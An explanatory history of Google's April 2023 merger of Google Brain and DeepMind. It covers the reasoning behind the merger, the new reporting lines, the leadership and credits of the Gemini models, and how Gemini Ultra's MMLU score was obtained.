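# The 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, and how Gemini's technical leadership was set up

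## Google's two AI labs before 2023, and the case for combining them

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence unit that Google created on 20 April 2023 by merging its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain was a deep learning group inside the company's research division, and DeepMind was a London lab that Google had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of the merged unit, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became Google's chief scientist. The unit's best-known product is Gemini, a family of AI models that handle text, computer code, images, audio and video. Google released the first version in December 2023, with Dean and the researcher Oriol Vinyals as its technical leads. This leadership lasted until August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job and Dean and Vinyals left Google.

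### Two labs with one owner

Dean has been interested in neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights, since his undergraduate thesis in 1990. He trained small networks on a 32-processor machine and had high hopes for it, but real problems turned out to need about a million times more computing power, he said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Some twenty years later, Google had that power. Dean, who had joined the company in 1999, co-founded Google Brain in 2011, according to Goldman (2024), in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*. The group was part of Google Research, the company's wider research division, and worked mainly from its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Its researchers helped invent the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models, and built TensorFlow, a software framework that many other labs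 adopted.

Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and a video game designer before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) reminded his staff that many people at the time considered general AI science fiction. Google bought the lab for $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. Dean helped inspect it before the purchase. In a 2026 interview, published in edited form in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalled flying to London, sitting through 13 half-hour talks, and then asking the DeepMind researcher Koray Kavukcuoglu to show him the code. DeepMind had 55 or 60 people then. It later built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

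The two labs were in different parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google Brain was a team within Google itself. DeepMind, as Silicon UK describes it, operated from Britain as one of Alphabet's "other bets", the group's label for businesses outside Google's core. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports, from a biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby, that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go, but Google kept it.

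Relations between the labs were poor, by most press accounts. The Next Web wrote of an internal rivalry, and Ynetnews' *AI wars*, drawing on reporting by the technology news site The Information, described years of hostility, mostly over ethical oversight. Less has been published about how their daily work differed, and most of it comes from people who later ran the merged unit. Google Brain allocated its compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips, that AI models need for training and use) by quota. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, an interviewer told Dean that a former OpenAI engineering executive who had later worked at Google thought OpenAI would bet everything on one project, whereas at Google everyone had a quota. Dean said he "would somewhat agree". DeepMind's leaders talked more about a long-term goal. Hassabis said in TheWrap's *Can Demis Hassabis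 Save Google?* that the lab had followed a 20-year plan towards human-level AI from its start, with the Go victory as a milestone.

The contrast between the labs was limited. In the 2026 interview, Kavukcuoglu described AI research in general ten years earlier as academic and exploratory, with little thought given to how to organize a team. People also moved between the labs. Vinyals started at Google Brain, where he and Dean worked on distillation, a way of transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one. He later led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind.

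### The same kind of model, built twice

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In training, it predicts the next word trillions of times on text from the web and elsewhere. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal weights, to make the correct words more likely. Each word of training text is normally processed using the model's parameters, so the computation grows roughly as the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

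Meena, a Google chatbot model from before the pandemic, had 1.7 times the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 8.5 times the training data, so it took more than 14 times the computation to train (Patel and Nishball, 2023, *Google Gemini Eats The World*). Within months, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 65 times as many parameters as Meena. At that rate of growth, a second flagship model was a serious expense, even for a company that designed its own AI chips.

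Google was paying for several overlapping AI models. Google Brain's main language model was PaLM, which came out in 2022. PaLM 2 followed in the second quarter of 2023, according to IBM's *What is Google Gemini?*. DeepMind had its own language model, Gopher, and later its successor, Chinchilla, as well as Flamingo, which worked with both images and text. DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, while Google had Meena and later Bard. The work also overlapped within Google's own research groups. Dean told Latent Space that Google Brain had its language models in one place and multimodal models (which take in several kinds of material, such as text and pictures) in other parts of the group and of Google Research.

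While Google led the field, this duplication did little visible harm. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google already had a similar chatbot, Meena, which employees stuck at home during the pandemic had chatted with over lunch. Dean said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google had not released it sooner because the company judged chatbots by the standard of a search engine. They got facts wrong and sometimes wrote offensive things. He said the company underestimated how useful people would find them for tasks no one uses a search engine for, such as summarizing a text or drafting a note to the vet.

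By 1 February 2023, the Associated Press had run the headline *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023). Google opened Bard to a limited public on 21 March, and it compared badly with ChatGPT. OpenAI was also hiring away important researchers from both Google labs. Staff at both labs agreed that OpenAI had outflanked them, according to *"Gemini": Google and Deepmind develop GPT-4 competition*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. Alba and Love (2023) described the April merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hassabis acknowledged that the period after ChatGPT's release was a wake-up call.

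### Dean's argument for a single model

Dean's case for combining the labs starts from his view that general models will beat specialized ones in most cases, as he told Latent Space. Since 2011 he had also found that larger networks trained on more data give better results. But compute is limited at any given moment. If two labs each train a flagship model on half of Google's compute, each has to use fewer parameters, less text or both, and both models will be weaker than the single one Google could have trained.

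The same reasoning applies to people and ideas. A specialist who spends the year on PaLM cannot spend it on Chinchilla, and a good technique from one lab doesn't help the other if the two teams barely collaborate. Dean concluded that Google should put everything into one effort and train one model, multimodal from the start and "good at everything". Vinyals added in the 2026 interview that Google's products already ran on many separate machine learning models, and that a single model stronger than the average of these would improve many products at once.

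Dean set this out in a memo, of which he has given slightly different descriptions. In early 2026 he told Latent Space that he had written "a one-page memo saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources", and he named DeepMind's Chinchilla and Flamingo among the scattered projects. Later that year, in the interview that The Transcript Desk printed, the memo was half a page long. He stressed split ideas and split compute there, where earlier he had complained of split compute and split talent. (The Transcript Desk assigns a couple of the interview's jokes to different speakers in different places, so its attributions need some care, but the memo passage is Dean's throughout and fits what he had said before.)

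He gave the argument in older accounts without mentioning the memo. In December 2023 he wrote only that different teams were working on language models and wanted to start working together, as quoted in The Decoder's *How Google's Gemini AI model got its name*. In July 2024, at a conference that Goldman covered, he said the merger gave Google a better set of ideas and let it "pool the compute" for one large effort instead of "multiple fragmented efforts".

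The discrepancy over length hardly matters. A bigger problem is that outsiders have had to rely on Dean's descriptions of the memo, which he said in the later interview Google should probably release. He gave no date for it in either account. His claim that the memo "worked" and was the origin of Gemini is therefore one participant's recollection, from a time when Gemini was already a success.

The compute argument is better supported, because someone made it before anyone knew how Gemini would turn out. In March 2023 a person familiar with the situation told The Information that each lab had wanted its own competitor to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two such models would have needed so much computing power that the labs had "little choice but to work together", in wording quoted by The Decoder. Hassabis confirmed this in February 2026, telling Fortune that even Google "didn't have enough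 compute to have two, you know, frontier projects". His claim is stronger than Dean's that the split was wasteful, which could have been true with any amount of hardware.

Both versions are stronger arguments for a single model than for a single organization, since two labs can share a project and stay separate, as these two did for a while in early 2023. Hassabis gave a reason for merging the labs themselves in his message to staff on the day of the merger, when he wrote that the work ahead needed greater speed, stronger collaboration and simpler decision-making. On that view, a joint project between separately managed labs would have been too slow.

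Dean conceded that having large teams in London and California, eight hours apart, was "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought Google had since handled it well. DeepMind also stood to lose independence, which its founders had spent three years trying to expand. The 2026 interview doesn't cover that history. Concentrating resources on one effort can also shut out unfashionable ideas, which could still get some chips under a quota system. Both labs had made their names in years when small groups could try things out. But Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who later joined Gemini's leadership, said in the 2026 interview that one unified team is much better than five small, fragmented ones.

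### The name, and when the joint work began

Dean also chose the name. Google explained on its blog in May 2024 that the project's placeholder name had been "Titan", after Saturn's largest moon. Dean didn't like it. He proposed "Gemini", Latin for "twins", in a comment on a shared document, and the name stuck. The twins were the Google Brain and DeepMind teams, which Dean had identified in his December 2023 explanation by their models, PaLM and Chinchilla respectively. He was also thinking of NASA's Project Gemini, the crewed flights of the 1960s that prepared for the Apollo moon landings. Vinyals liked the comparison between training a large model and launching a rocket.

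The Gemini project was older than the merged unit, although Google's blog post puts the merger first and describes the Gemini models as the unit's first mission. Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, the April 2023 announcement, gives a similar impression by describing a series of powerful multimodal models as the first project that Dean *will* lead. The Information had reported in March, under the headline "Alphabet's Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI", that the labs were building a GPT-4 competitor together. That report already used the name Gemini and dated the start of the work to "recent weeks", after Bard's weak showing.

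Other evidence also suggests that joint work began some weeks before the merger, most likely in February or March 2023. Vinyals said in 2026 that he believed the team had started in early 2023. Hassabis told his staff on 20 April that he, Dean, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and the senior executive James Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". He may have meant more than Gemini, so the phrase alone does not date the project. By March the project had also existed long enough to drop its placeholder name. Google Brain's own line of models continued, and Google released PaLM 2 that spring, in the same quarter it first announced that Gemini was in training. By then Dean, Google's most senior AI research executive, had been on the project for some time. He was its sponsor and, according to the March report, was also writing code for it.

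## What the April 2023 merger changed: units, jobs and reporting lines

Google told its employees about the merger in two memos on 20 April 2023 and published both the same day. In his memo, included in the blog post by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai explained which teams would move and what Dean would do. In the other, Hassabis named the people who would run research and product in the new unit. Neither memo gave a full organization chart. Hassabis expected his staff to have "lots of questions" about what the unit would look like and pointed them to a town hall meeting the next day.

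### The units

Google Brain left Google Research and joined DeepMind. The rest of Google Research continued as a separate division under James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, who also kept his existing teams. Pichai said it would keep working on quantum computing, algorithms and computing theory, security and privacy, responsible AI, and research on health, the climate and sustainability. Alba and Love (2023) reported in the Bloomberg article *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Manyika had already taken over a set of emerging technology projects that year, when another executive, Clay Bavor, left the company.

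After the split, Google Research kept Responsible AI and evidently some model building, because Google consolidated the two units' model-building teams a year later, in April 2024. PYMNTS's *Google Consolidates AI-Building Teams Across Research and DeepMind* reported that the same reorganization moved Google Research's responsibility teams into Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's place in Alphabet's accounts also changed. In February 2023, about two months before it announced the merger with Google Brain, Alphabet said that from the first quarter it would stop accounting for DeepMind as a separate venture under "Other Bets", because the lab was working more and more with the rest of the company. DeepMind's costs would go under unallocated corporate costs, which Alphabet does not charge to any one of its businesses. In *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023),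 a notice from the day of the merger, Alphabet said it would report Google DeepMind under the same heading from the second quarter.

The merged unit was much larger than DeepMind had been. The Information, which publishes organization charts of technology companies, counted about 5,600 employees under Hassabis in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. The earlier figure covers only DeepMind, because it dates from just before the merger. The later one includes several teams that joined after Google Brain, so the difference overstates how many people Google Brain brought.

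Google was still combining the two labs in July 2023, three months after announcing the merger. That month, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Hassabis told The Verge's editor, Nilay Patel, that the structure was "still evolving" and that he had wanted to make sure he didn't break anything. He kept referring to "both teams", until Patel asked whether he had one team or two. Hassabis said he had one, a "super unit", which he expected to be a single entity by the end of the summer. The groups still had to settle what to focus on and which overlapping projects to drop. Early in the interview he called the two labs' cultures "quite different", but later he said they were a lot more similar than the press had reported.

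### The people

The two memos and the trade press describe the senior jobs as follows. "Implied" marks a reporting line that neither memo states but that follows from their wording.

| Job after the merger | Holder | Previous job | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, DeepMind | Pichai (implied) |
| Chief scientist, Google Research and Google DeepMind | Jeff Dean | Senior vice president, Google Research and AI | Pichai |
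| Head of research and of the Scientific Board, Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Vice president of research, DeepMind | Hassabis (implied) |
| Member of the research leadership team, Google DeepMind | Zoubin Ghahramani | Lead of Google Brain | Kavukcuoglu |
| Vice president of product, Google DeepMind | Eli Collins | Vice president of product, Google Research | Hassabis (implied) |
| Head of Google Research | James Manyika | Senior vice president, technology and society | Not stated |

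The new leadership team included executives from both groups, as SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) described, but the reporting lines favoured DeepMind. Ghahramani had led Google Brain, as Tech Newsday's *Google forms new AI research unit, Google DeepMind* (2023) noted. After the merger he reported to Kavukcuoglu, who had been DeepMind's head of research, so he had two DeepMind executives above him. Collins moved from Google Research to join what Hassabis called his "leads team".

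Hassabis also announced a new Scientific Board to "oversee research progress and direction of the unit". Kavukcuoglu would lead it, and its members would come from across the merged groups. Three people from DeepMind (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Shane Legg, another co-founder of the lab) and two from Google Brain (Dean and Ghahramani) were to choose the members "in the coming days". On paper, the board gave Google Brain's leaders a say over research that they no longer had as managers, although DeepMind supplied its leader and most of the people choosing its members.

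How much that say was worth is unknown. Google does not appear to have published the board's membership or anything it decided. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board could stop a project or only comment on it, or how long it lasted. (It is easy to confuse with the Scientific Advisory Board of a sister company that works on drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs (2023) had named four Nobel laureates to that board in January, but they were outside advisers and had no role in the merger.)

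### Dean's new post

Dean had been a senior fellow and the senior vice president in charge of Google Research and AI, according to ETCentric's *Google Restructures AI Research Units into Google DeepMind*. In his memo, Pichai gave him "the elevated role of Google's Chief Scientist", reporting to Pichai. Dean would serve as chief scientist to both Google Research and Google DeepMind, and would work alongside Demis Hassabis to help set the direction of the company's AI research. He would also lead its most critical technical projects. The first of these, "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", was Gemini.

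Alba and Love described the appointment more modestly, citing two people familiar with the matter who said Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams. The two spoke anonymously because they were not free to discuss internal business. They agreed with the memo that Dean would work with both units and report directly to Pichai.

Both descriptions can be true, because they are about different aspects of the job. Pichai's word "elevated" fits its scope, which included two research organizations and the company's most important AI project. Bloomberg's sources were talking about how many people would work under Dean. The published memos support them by implying that Dean had lost his teams, although neither says he was leaving management. He had run Google Research, but on 20 April Google Brain went to Hassabis and the rest went to Manyika, and neither memo gave Dean another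 division.

It is harder to say whether this was a promotion. Neither the memos nor Bloomberg's sources explain whose idea the change was. Dean was reportedly writing code for Gemini by March, so a post with technical authority and few managerial duties may well have suited him. But "elevated" is weak evidence of a promotion, because a company taking a division away from one of its most respected engineers would probably describe his next job that way whether or not it was one.

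The appointment also gave Gemini two lines of authority. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would "lead the development of our most capable and responsible general AI systems" and that Dean would head the multimodal models, and both descriptions cover Gemini. Hassabis had a chief executive's normal powers over the staff in his unit, such as hiring them and assigning them to projects. Dean was to direct the technical work on Gemini without managing those staff, and he did not report to Hassabis. If the two had disagreed about, say, how many chips to commit to a training run, neither could have overruled the other by rank, so they would have had to reach an agreement or take the matter to Pichai.

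This fits poorly with Hassabis's wish, in his memo of the same day, to simplify decision-making. A single line of command would have been simpler, but it would have put Dean under Hassabis, whose company he had once inspected for Google. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the plan was for the lab to report to Dean, according to City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Having Dean report to Hassabis instead could have made the merger look like a takeover of Google Brain. Dean's second role, as chief scientist to Google Research, also gave him a formal position in a division that Hassabis did not control.

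Neither memo gives these reasons, so they are inference. Hassabis's account offers some support for the idea that the leaders had agreed on the arrangement among themselves. When Patel suggested that Pichai had simply ordered the merger, Hassabis replied that it "wasn't like that" and that it came out of a conversation between Pichai and the heads of the groups involved. In the Gemini credits of December 2023, Dean's title for his part in the project was narrower: overall technical lead, which he shared with Vinyals.

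### The chatbot stayed with search

Google DeepMind was to build the company's most advanced models, but it did not run Bard, the chatbot through which most people would use them. Sissie Hsiao led the business unit that included Bard and Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. In March 2023, a few weeks before the merger, she had assigned the Assistant's engineering vice president to Bard, according to Gizmodo's *Google Shuffles Assistant Leadership to Focus on Bard AI*. The Bard team was part of Knowledge & Information, Prabhakar Raghavan's division, which was responsible for search, advertising, maps and shopping.

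Neither April memo mentions Bard. Collins was vice president of product, but that role did not put him in charge of the chatbot, and Hassabis wrote only of "close collaboration" with Google's product divisions. In public, Hassabis was content with this. In July he told Patel that his unit could do more ambitious things with the product teams from inside Google than from outside. He said DeepMind had long had an applied group for such work, with hundreds of launches. But in each case another part of Google owned the product. A new Gemini model likewise had to pass from Hassabis's unit to Raghavan's before it reached the chatbot's users.

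This lasted for eighteen months. On 17 October 2024, Pichai (2024) told employees in *The AI opportunity* that Hsiao's team would join Google DeepMind under Hassabis. By then Google had renamed Bard the Gemini app. The Assistant teams that worked on devices and the home moved to the hardware division. The same day, Raghavan gave up his division to become Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox, a longtime search executive, took it over. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* treated the chatbot's transfer as part of a wider shake-up of search.

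Martin Peers of The Information thought Pichai was belatedly correcting his own mistake. In his column for The Briefing, *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw* (2024), he argued that leaving the release of AI products outside Hassabis's control had limited Google's ability to compete with OpenAI. The people who built the technology had not been involved in rolling it out. When racist responses from the chatbot caused an uproar in early 2024, Hassabis's staff were frustrated, and he told them that communication across Google would improve. Peers thought a single boss would better ensure this. He added that both teams had been spending money adjusting the same underlying Gemini models.

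Pichai came close to confirming the point about money when he wrote that the move would make "post-training work proceed more efficiently". Post-training is the training a model gets after its main training run, to shape how it responds to users. If two teams do this separately for one model, they waste compute and effort, similar to the waste that Google had merged its labs to prevent.

The uproar is weaker evidence for Peers's case. Hassabis's staff might have caught the problem if they had controlled the release, but the column doesn't show that they would have, and a product can go wrong under one boss too. Peers also doesn't estimate how much the split held Google back. ChatGPT had 11 million paying subscribers by September 2024, but it was already ahead before the merger.

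Google does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. Pichai's memo, which came out before the column, is the closest it came to a reply. He presented the transfer as the next step in simplifying the company's structure, after the creation of Google DeepMind, and admitted no mistake. He expected it to improve "feedback loops" between the teams and get new models into the app faster. Both would have been useful in April 2023, and Pichai did not explain why he had waited. He may have waited because Hassabis already had two labs to combine and had not finished by July of that year.

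## Who led Gemini, and what the Gemini 1.0 credits show

Pichai's April 2023 memo named only Dean to lead the new multimodal models. In August, The Information reported that Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, both from DeepMind, were running the project with him. Google published formal titles on 6 December 2023 in the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report released with the first version. Its credits list Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu as program leads, and Dean and Vinyals as overall technical leads.

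In 2014, while still at Google Brain, Vinyals published a method called sequence-to-sequence learning with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le. One neural network reads a sequence, such as an English sentence, and condenses it into a list of numbers. A second network turns those numbers into another sequence, such as the French translation. The Gemini report cites this paper among the work it builds on. The smallest Gemini models also relied on distillation, which Vinyals had worked on with Dean.

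At DeepMind, Vinyals co-wrote *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Gopher, and the later paper on Chinchilla. *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, also counts him among the main contributors to AlphaFold. By 2026 he was a vice president of research, according to 钟's *谷歌AI核心管理层洗牌* (2026). Dean co-wrote the PaLM paper. Both of Gemini's technical leads had therefore helped write up language models that the labs had built separately, and they already knew how to work with each other.

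### The launch

Pichai and Hassabis signed the launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (2023), with Hassabis signing "on behalf of the Gemini team". In it, Pichai called the models the first realization of the vision behind Google DeepMind. The models came in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use, and Nano, which was small enough to run on a phone.

Only the two smaller sizes reached the public that day. Bard began using a version of Pro, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, and Nano went into Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone. Developers got access to Pro a week later. Most people could not yet try Ultra, the model with the record scores, because Google held it back until early 2024 for more safety testing and training.

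Google also drew criticism for a demonstration video in which Gemini appeared to respond to speech and live footage in real time. Google's staff had used still frames and written prompts, and cut the waiting times. The company replied that the prompts and the model's answers were real, though shortened.

The headline result was Ultra's score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. The exam's authors put human experts at 89.8%, and no model had passed that mark before. Ultra did so with a new procedure that Google had devised:

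1. The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using a different set of questions.
3. If too few agree, the model gives the single answer it rates most probable, without written reasoning.

The third step matters because written reasoning can make a model's answers worse on questions where it keeps contradicting itself. An appendix to the launch report compares the procedure with two simpler ones, using both Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4.

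| How the model answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Google's new procedure | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra was ahead only in the last row. It was also behind on the more usual form of the test, in which the model first sees five sample questions with answers, scoring 83.7% against the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Google also ran GPT-4 through the new procedure, so the comparison was not rigged, but Ultra's lead depended on a method that suited it much better than it suited GPT-4. The announcement mentioned a "new benchmark approach", but the single-answer scores appeared only in the report.

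Judging by the MMLU results, Google had caught up with a model OpenAI had released nine months earlier. That was still a large step from PaLM 2, which scored 78.4%. Ultra set records on 30 of the 32 benchmarks in the report, including all 20 that involved images, video or speech. One exception was HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

The Gemini Team treated it as an open question whether a model trained on every kind of material at once could match systems built for one kind, and concluded that it could. The image, video and speech results therefore support Dean's argument for a single model, specifically his view that general models beat specialised ones. They are weaker evidence that Google had to pool its compute. Ultra ran on chips in several data centres and was significantly larger in scale than PaLM 2, but Google did not publish how much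 compute it used, so nobody outside the company can work out what either lab could have trained with half as much.

### Five levels of credit

The credits run to nine pages and list people under five roles. The top two roles are the program leads, responsible for "the organizational aspects of the Gemini effort", and the overall technical leads, responsible for its technical direction. Below them, 36 leads headed sub-teams in 16 areas, from text and data to product and operations. Several hundred core contributors had a "significant impact throughout the project", and several hundred contributors were partly involved.

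Three of the four people at the top came from DeepMind, which fits the reporting lines Google had announced in April. The technical leadership was split evenly between Brain and DeepMind. Dean and Vinyals shared a title marked "equal contribution", so neither ranked above the other on paper. The phrase adds little, however, because contributions were equal within every role, according to a note at the end.

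These titles also separated Hassabis's authority from Dean's, which had overlapped in the April memos. Hassabis was responsible for the organization, and Dean and Vinyals for the technology. Some decisions, such as how many chips to give a training run, involve both. The definitions don't cover such decisions, and the credits, written after the work was finished, can't show who made them, who proposed an idea, who overruled whom, or how often the four leaders disagreed.

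Seniority at Google did not determine a person's place on the list. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, was a core contributor but not a lead. James Manyika, who ran Google Research, was a contributor, one level lower. Zoubin Ghahramani, who led Google Brain until the merger, appears only in the acknowledgements, along with Pichai and the head of Bard, Sissie Hsiao. Ghahramani had no credited role on Gemini, although other people from Google Brain had important jobs on it.

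Manyika's presence also shows that the project extended beyond Hassabis's unit. The report calls Gemini "a cross-Google effort" and lists Google Research, the search division, the cloud business and others as participants. The program leads therefore organized the work of some people whose bosses were outside Google DeepMind.

According to the same closing note, names within each role are in random order. This can't be literally true of the sub-team leads, who are grouped by area. In all ten areas with more than one lead, the names are in alphabetical order by first name, and the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 239 million. This doesn't change how to read the credits, since alphabetical order indicates no more about rank than random order does. Rohan Anil is listed first among the leads because text is the first area and his first name comes alphabetically before those of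 the other text leads, which start with S and Y.

The Gemini 1.0 credits list safety as its own sub-team, with the same formal standing as data or text. It had one lead, Jilin Chen, while operations had five. The number of leads is a poor measure of how much Google cared about safety, because audio, product and three other areas also had a single lead, and the credits do not give the size of any sub-team. Some of the safety work took place outside the sub-team. A group outside the development team ran the tests used for governance and review, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council set targets in areas such as child safety.

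### Leaders from both labs

The report does not give each person's former lab, but the author lists of earlier papers allow an estimate. PaLM 2, from the Google Brain side, lists 12 of the 36 sub-team leads as authors, and Gopher, from DeepMind, lists seven. None appear on both papers, and 17 appear on neither.

| Area | PaLM 2 authors | Gopher authors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Rohan Anil, Yonghui Wu | Sebastian Borgeaud | |
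| Vision | Jiahui Yu | | Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, Radu Soricut |
| Audio | | | Johan Schalkwyk |
| Data | Andrew Dai | Katie Millican | Anja Hauth |
| Fine-tuning | Slav Petrov | | David Silver |
| Instruction tuning | Melvin Johnson | | |
| Reinforcement learning techniques | | | Ioannis Antonoglou, Julian Schrittwieser |
| Human data | | Amelia Glaese | |
| Safety | | | Jilin Chen |
| Tool use | | | Emily Pitler, Timothy Lillicrap |
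| Evaluation | Orhan Firat | Angeliki Lazaridou | |
| Infrastructure | Michael Isard, Paul Barham | Tom Hennigan | James Molloy |
| Codebase and parallelism | Benjamin Lee, Yuanzhong Xu | | Fabio Viola, Malcolm Reynolds |
| Ecosystem | | | Ryan Doherty |
| Product | | | Eli Collins |
| Operations | Erica Moreira | Eliza Rutherford, Kareem Ayoub | Clemens Meyer, Megha Goel |

Five of the ten areas with more than one lead had leads from both PaLM 2 and Gopher. Text and evaluation are the clearest cases. Anil and Wu, from PaLM 2, led text with Borgeaud, the second author of the Gopher paper. Firat, from PaLM 2, led evaluation with Lazaridou, from Gopher. The other three areas were data, infrastructure and operations.

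Other papers show a similar pattern. The paper on DeepMind's Flamingo lists Alayrac and Reynolds as authors, so vision and the codebase each had leads from both labs. Silver, who led fine-tuning with Petrov, was a DeepMind researcher. The other two shared areas were reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and tool use. Schrittwieser, a reinforcement learning lead, had worked on DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, and nothing in these author lists links either lead in that area to Google Brain. The lists don't show whether the tool use leads came from both labs.

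Being an author of a lab's paper did not always mean working there. James Bradbury, a core contributor to Gemini, was an author of both PaLM 2 and Gopher. PaLM 2 came out around the time of the merger and drew on people from across Google, whereas the Gopher paper was two years old. The 12 to 7 count therefore can't show that Google Brain got more of the jobs. With evidence from other papers and known jobs, such as Collins's at Google Research, the count is about 15 leads from Google's side and 11 from DeepMind's, with ten unassigned.

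The pairing is more informative than the totals. Google could have chosen one lab's head of text or evaluation over the other's, but in most of the shared areas it evidently did not. It may have wanted a balance, or may have let people keep the work they were already doing. Nobody in these areas had to report to a former rival, and each sub-team had someone who knew how the other lab did things. The drawback was that decisions needed agreement among two to five people. The credits don't show whether this slowed the work, though Google announced the model less than eight months after the merger.

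### The revised credits and the word "co-lead"

By April 2024, Google had revised the technical report. The four people at the top kept their titles, but the credits now had a second hierarchy for the Gemini app, formerly Bard. Hsiao and Amar Subramanya were its program leads. It had four overall technical leads, Adam Sadovsky, Quoc Le, Trevor Strohman and Yonghui Wu, and more than 40 leads for areas such as factuality and multilingual use. Three of those area leads had "safety" in their titles, as did Chen, who stayed on the main list.

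In December, Hsiao and Subramanya were listed only in the acknowledgements, and Sadovsky, Le and Strohman were among the ordinary contributors. The revised report covers the chatbot's own versions of Gemini in more detail, so it had to credit the people who made them. Most of the changes were probably not promotions, and many of these people presumably had the same jobs before.

Petrov's new title looks more like a real change. He had co-led fine-tuning with Silver, and now he was "Overall Gemini Post-Training Lead", responsible for the technical direction of all post-training. Silver was still listed as co-lead of fine-tuning, but with no other co-lead. Petrov and Wu, the last two names on the PaLM 2 paper, both held posts just below Dean and Vinyals or, for the app, beside them.

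The revised credits also support part of Martin Peers's later criticism that two teams were spending money adjusting the same models. Google was producing one set of post-trained models for the app and another for developers, and the app had three fine-tuning leads of its own. Some of that work was necessary because a chatbot and a developer tool need to behave differently. A single post-training lead could reduce the overlap, but the app's staff still belonged to another division.

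The credits can confuse readers of later news about Gemini. In the December 2023 report, "Co-Lead" meant someone who jointly led one sub-team, and 30 people had that title, but Dean and Vinyals did not. By 2026 journalists were using "Gemini co-lead" for the few people in charge of the whole project. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) refers to both of Gemini's co-leads, evidently meaning Dean and Vinyals. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) uses the term for Noam Shazeer, who is not in the 2023 credits.

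## How well the arrangement worked, and how it ended

Google merged its labs to get a single model effort, faster decisions and a model that could compete with OpenAI's. In the summer of 2023, The Information reported that the two groups were still reconciling their differences "over everything from remote work to code". Meanwhile, hundreds of people were rushing to release Gemini that fall.

The argument over code directly affected the model, because people training one large model together need to use the same software. The two labs evidently agreed by December, since the Gemini 1.0 credits list a single codebase sub-team with leads from both. There is no similar evidence of how they settled the question of remote work. Apart from Ultra, the release came close to the planned date.

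Hassabis thought the wider adjustment took much longer. According to 肖圆 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, he told Fortune in early 2026 that the unit had needed a year to eighteen months to learn to work as Google's "engine room", building models for the rest of the company to use. If he was counting from the merger, that period ended between April and October 2024, around the time Pichai gave him the chatbot team.

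### Shazeer's return and Kavukcuoglu's rise

Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's only overall technical leads until August 2024, when Noam Shazeer returned to Google and became the third. He had left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google spent more than $2 billion to license the company's technology and bring back Shazeer and part of his team, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026), which noted that other reports put the figure at $2.7 billion.

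Koray Kavukcuoglu was a program lead in 2023. By May 2026 people were also calling him a co-lead. That month he, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer gave a joint interview, which The Transcript Desk published under the heading "Gemini co-leads". The label seems to have been a description rather than an appointment. Google's company profile of him, from before August 2026, gives his titles as chief technology officer of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google.

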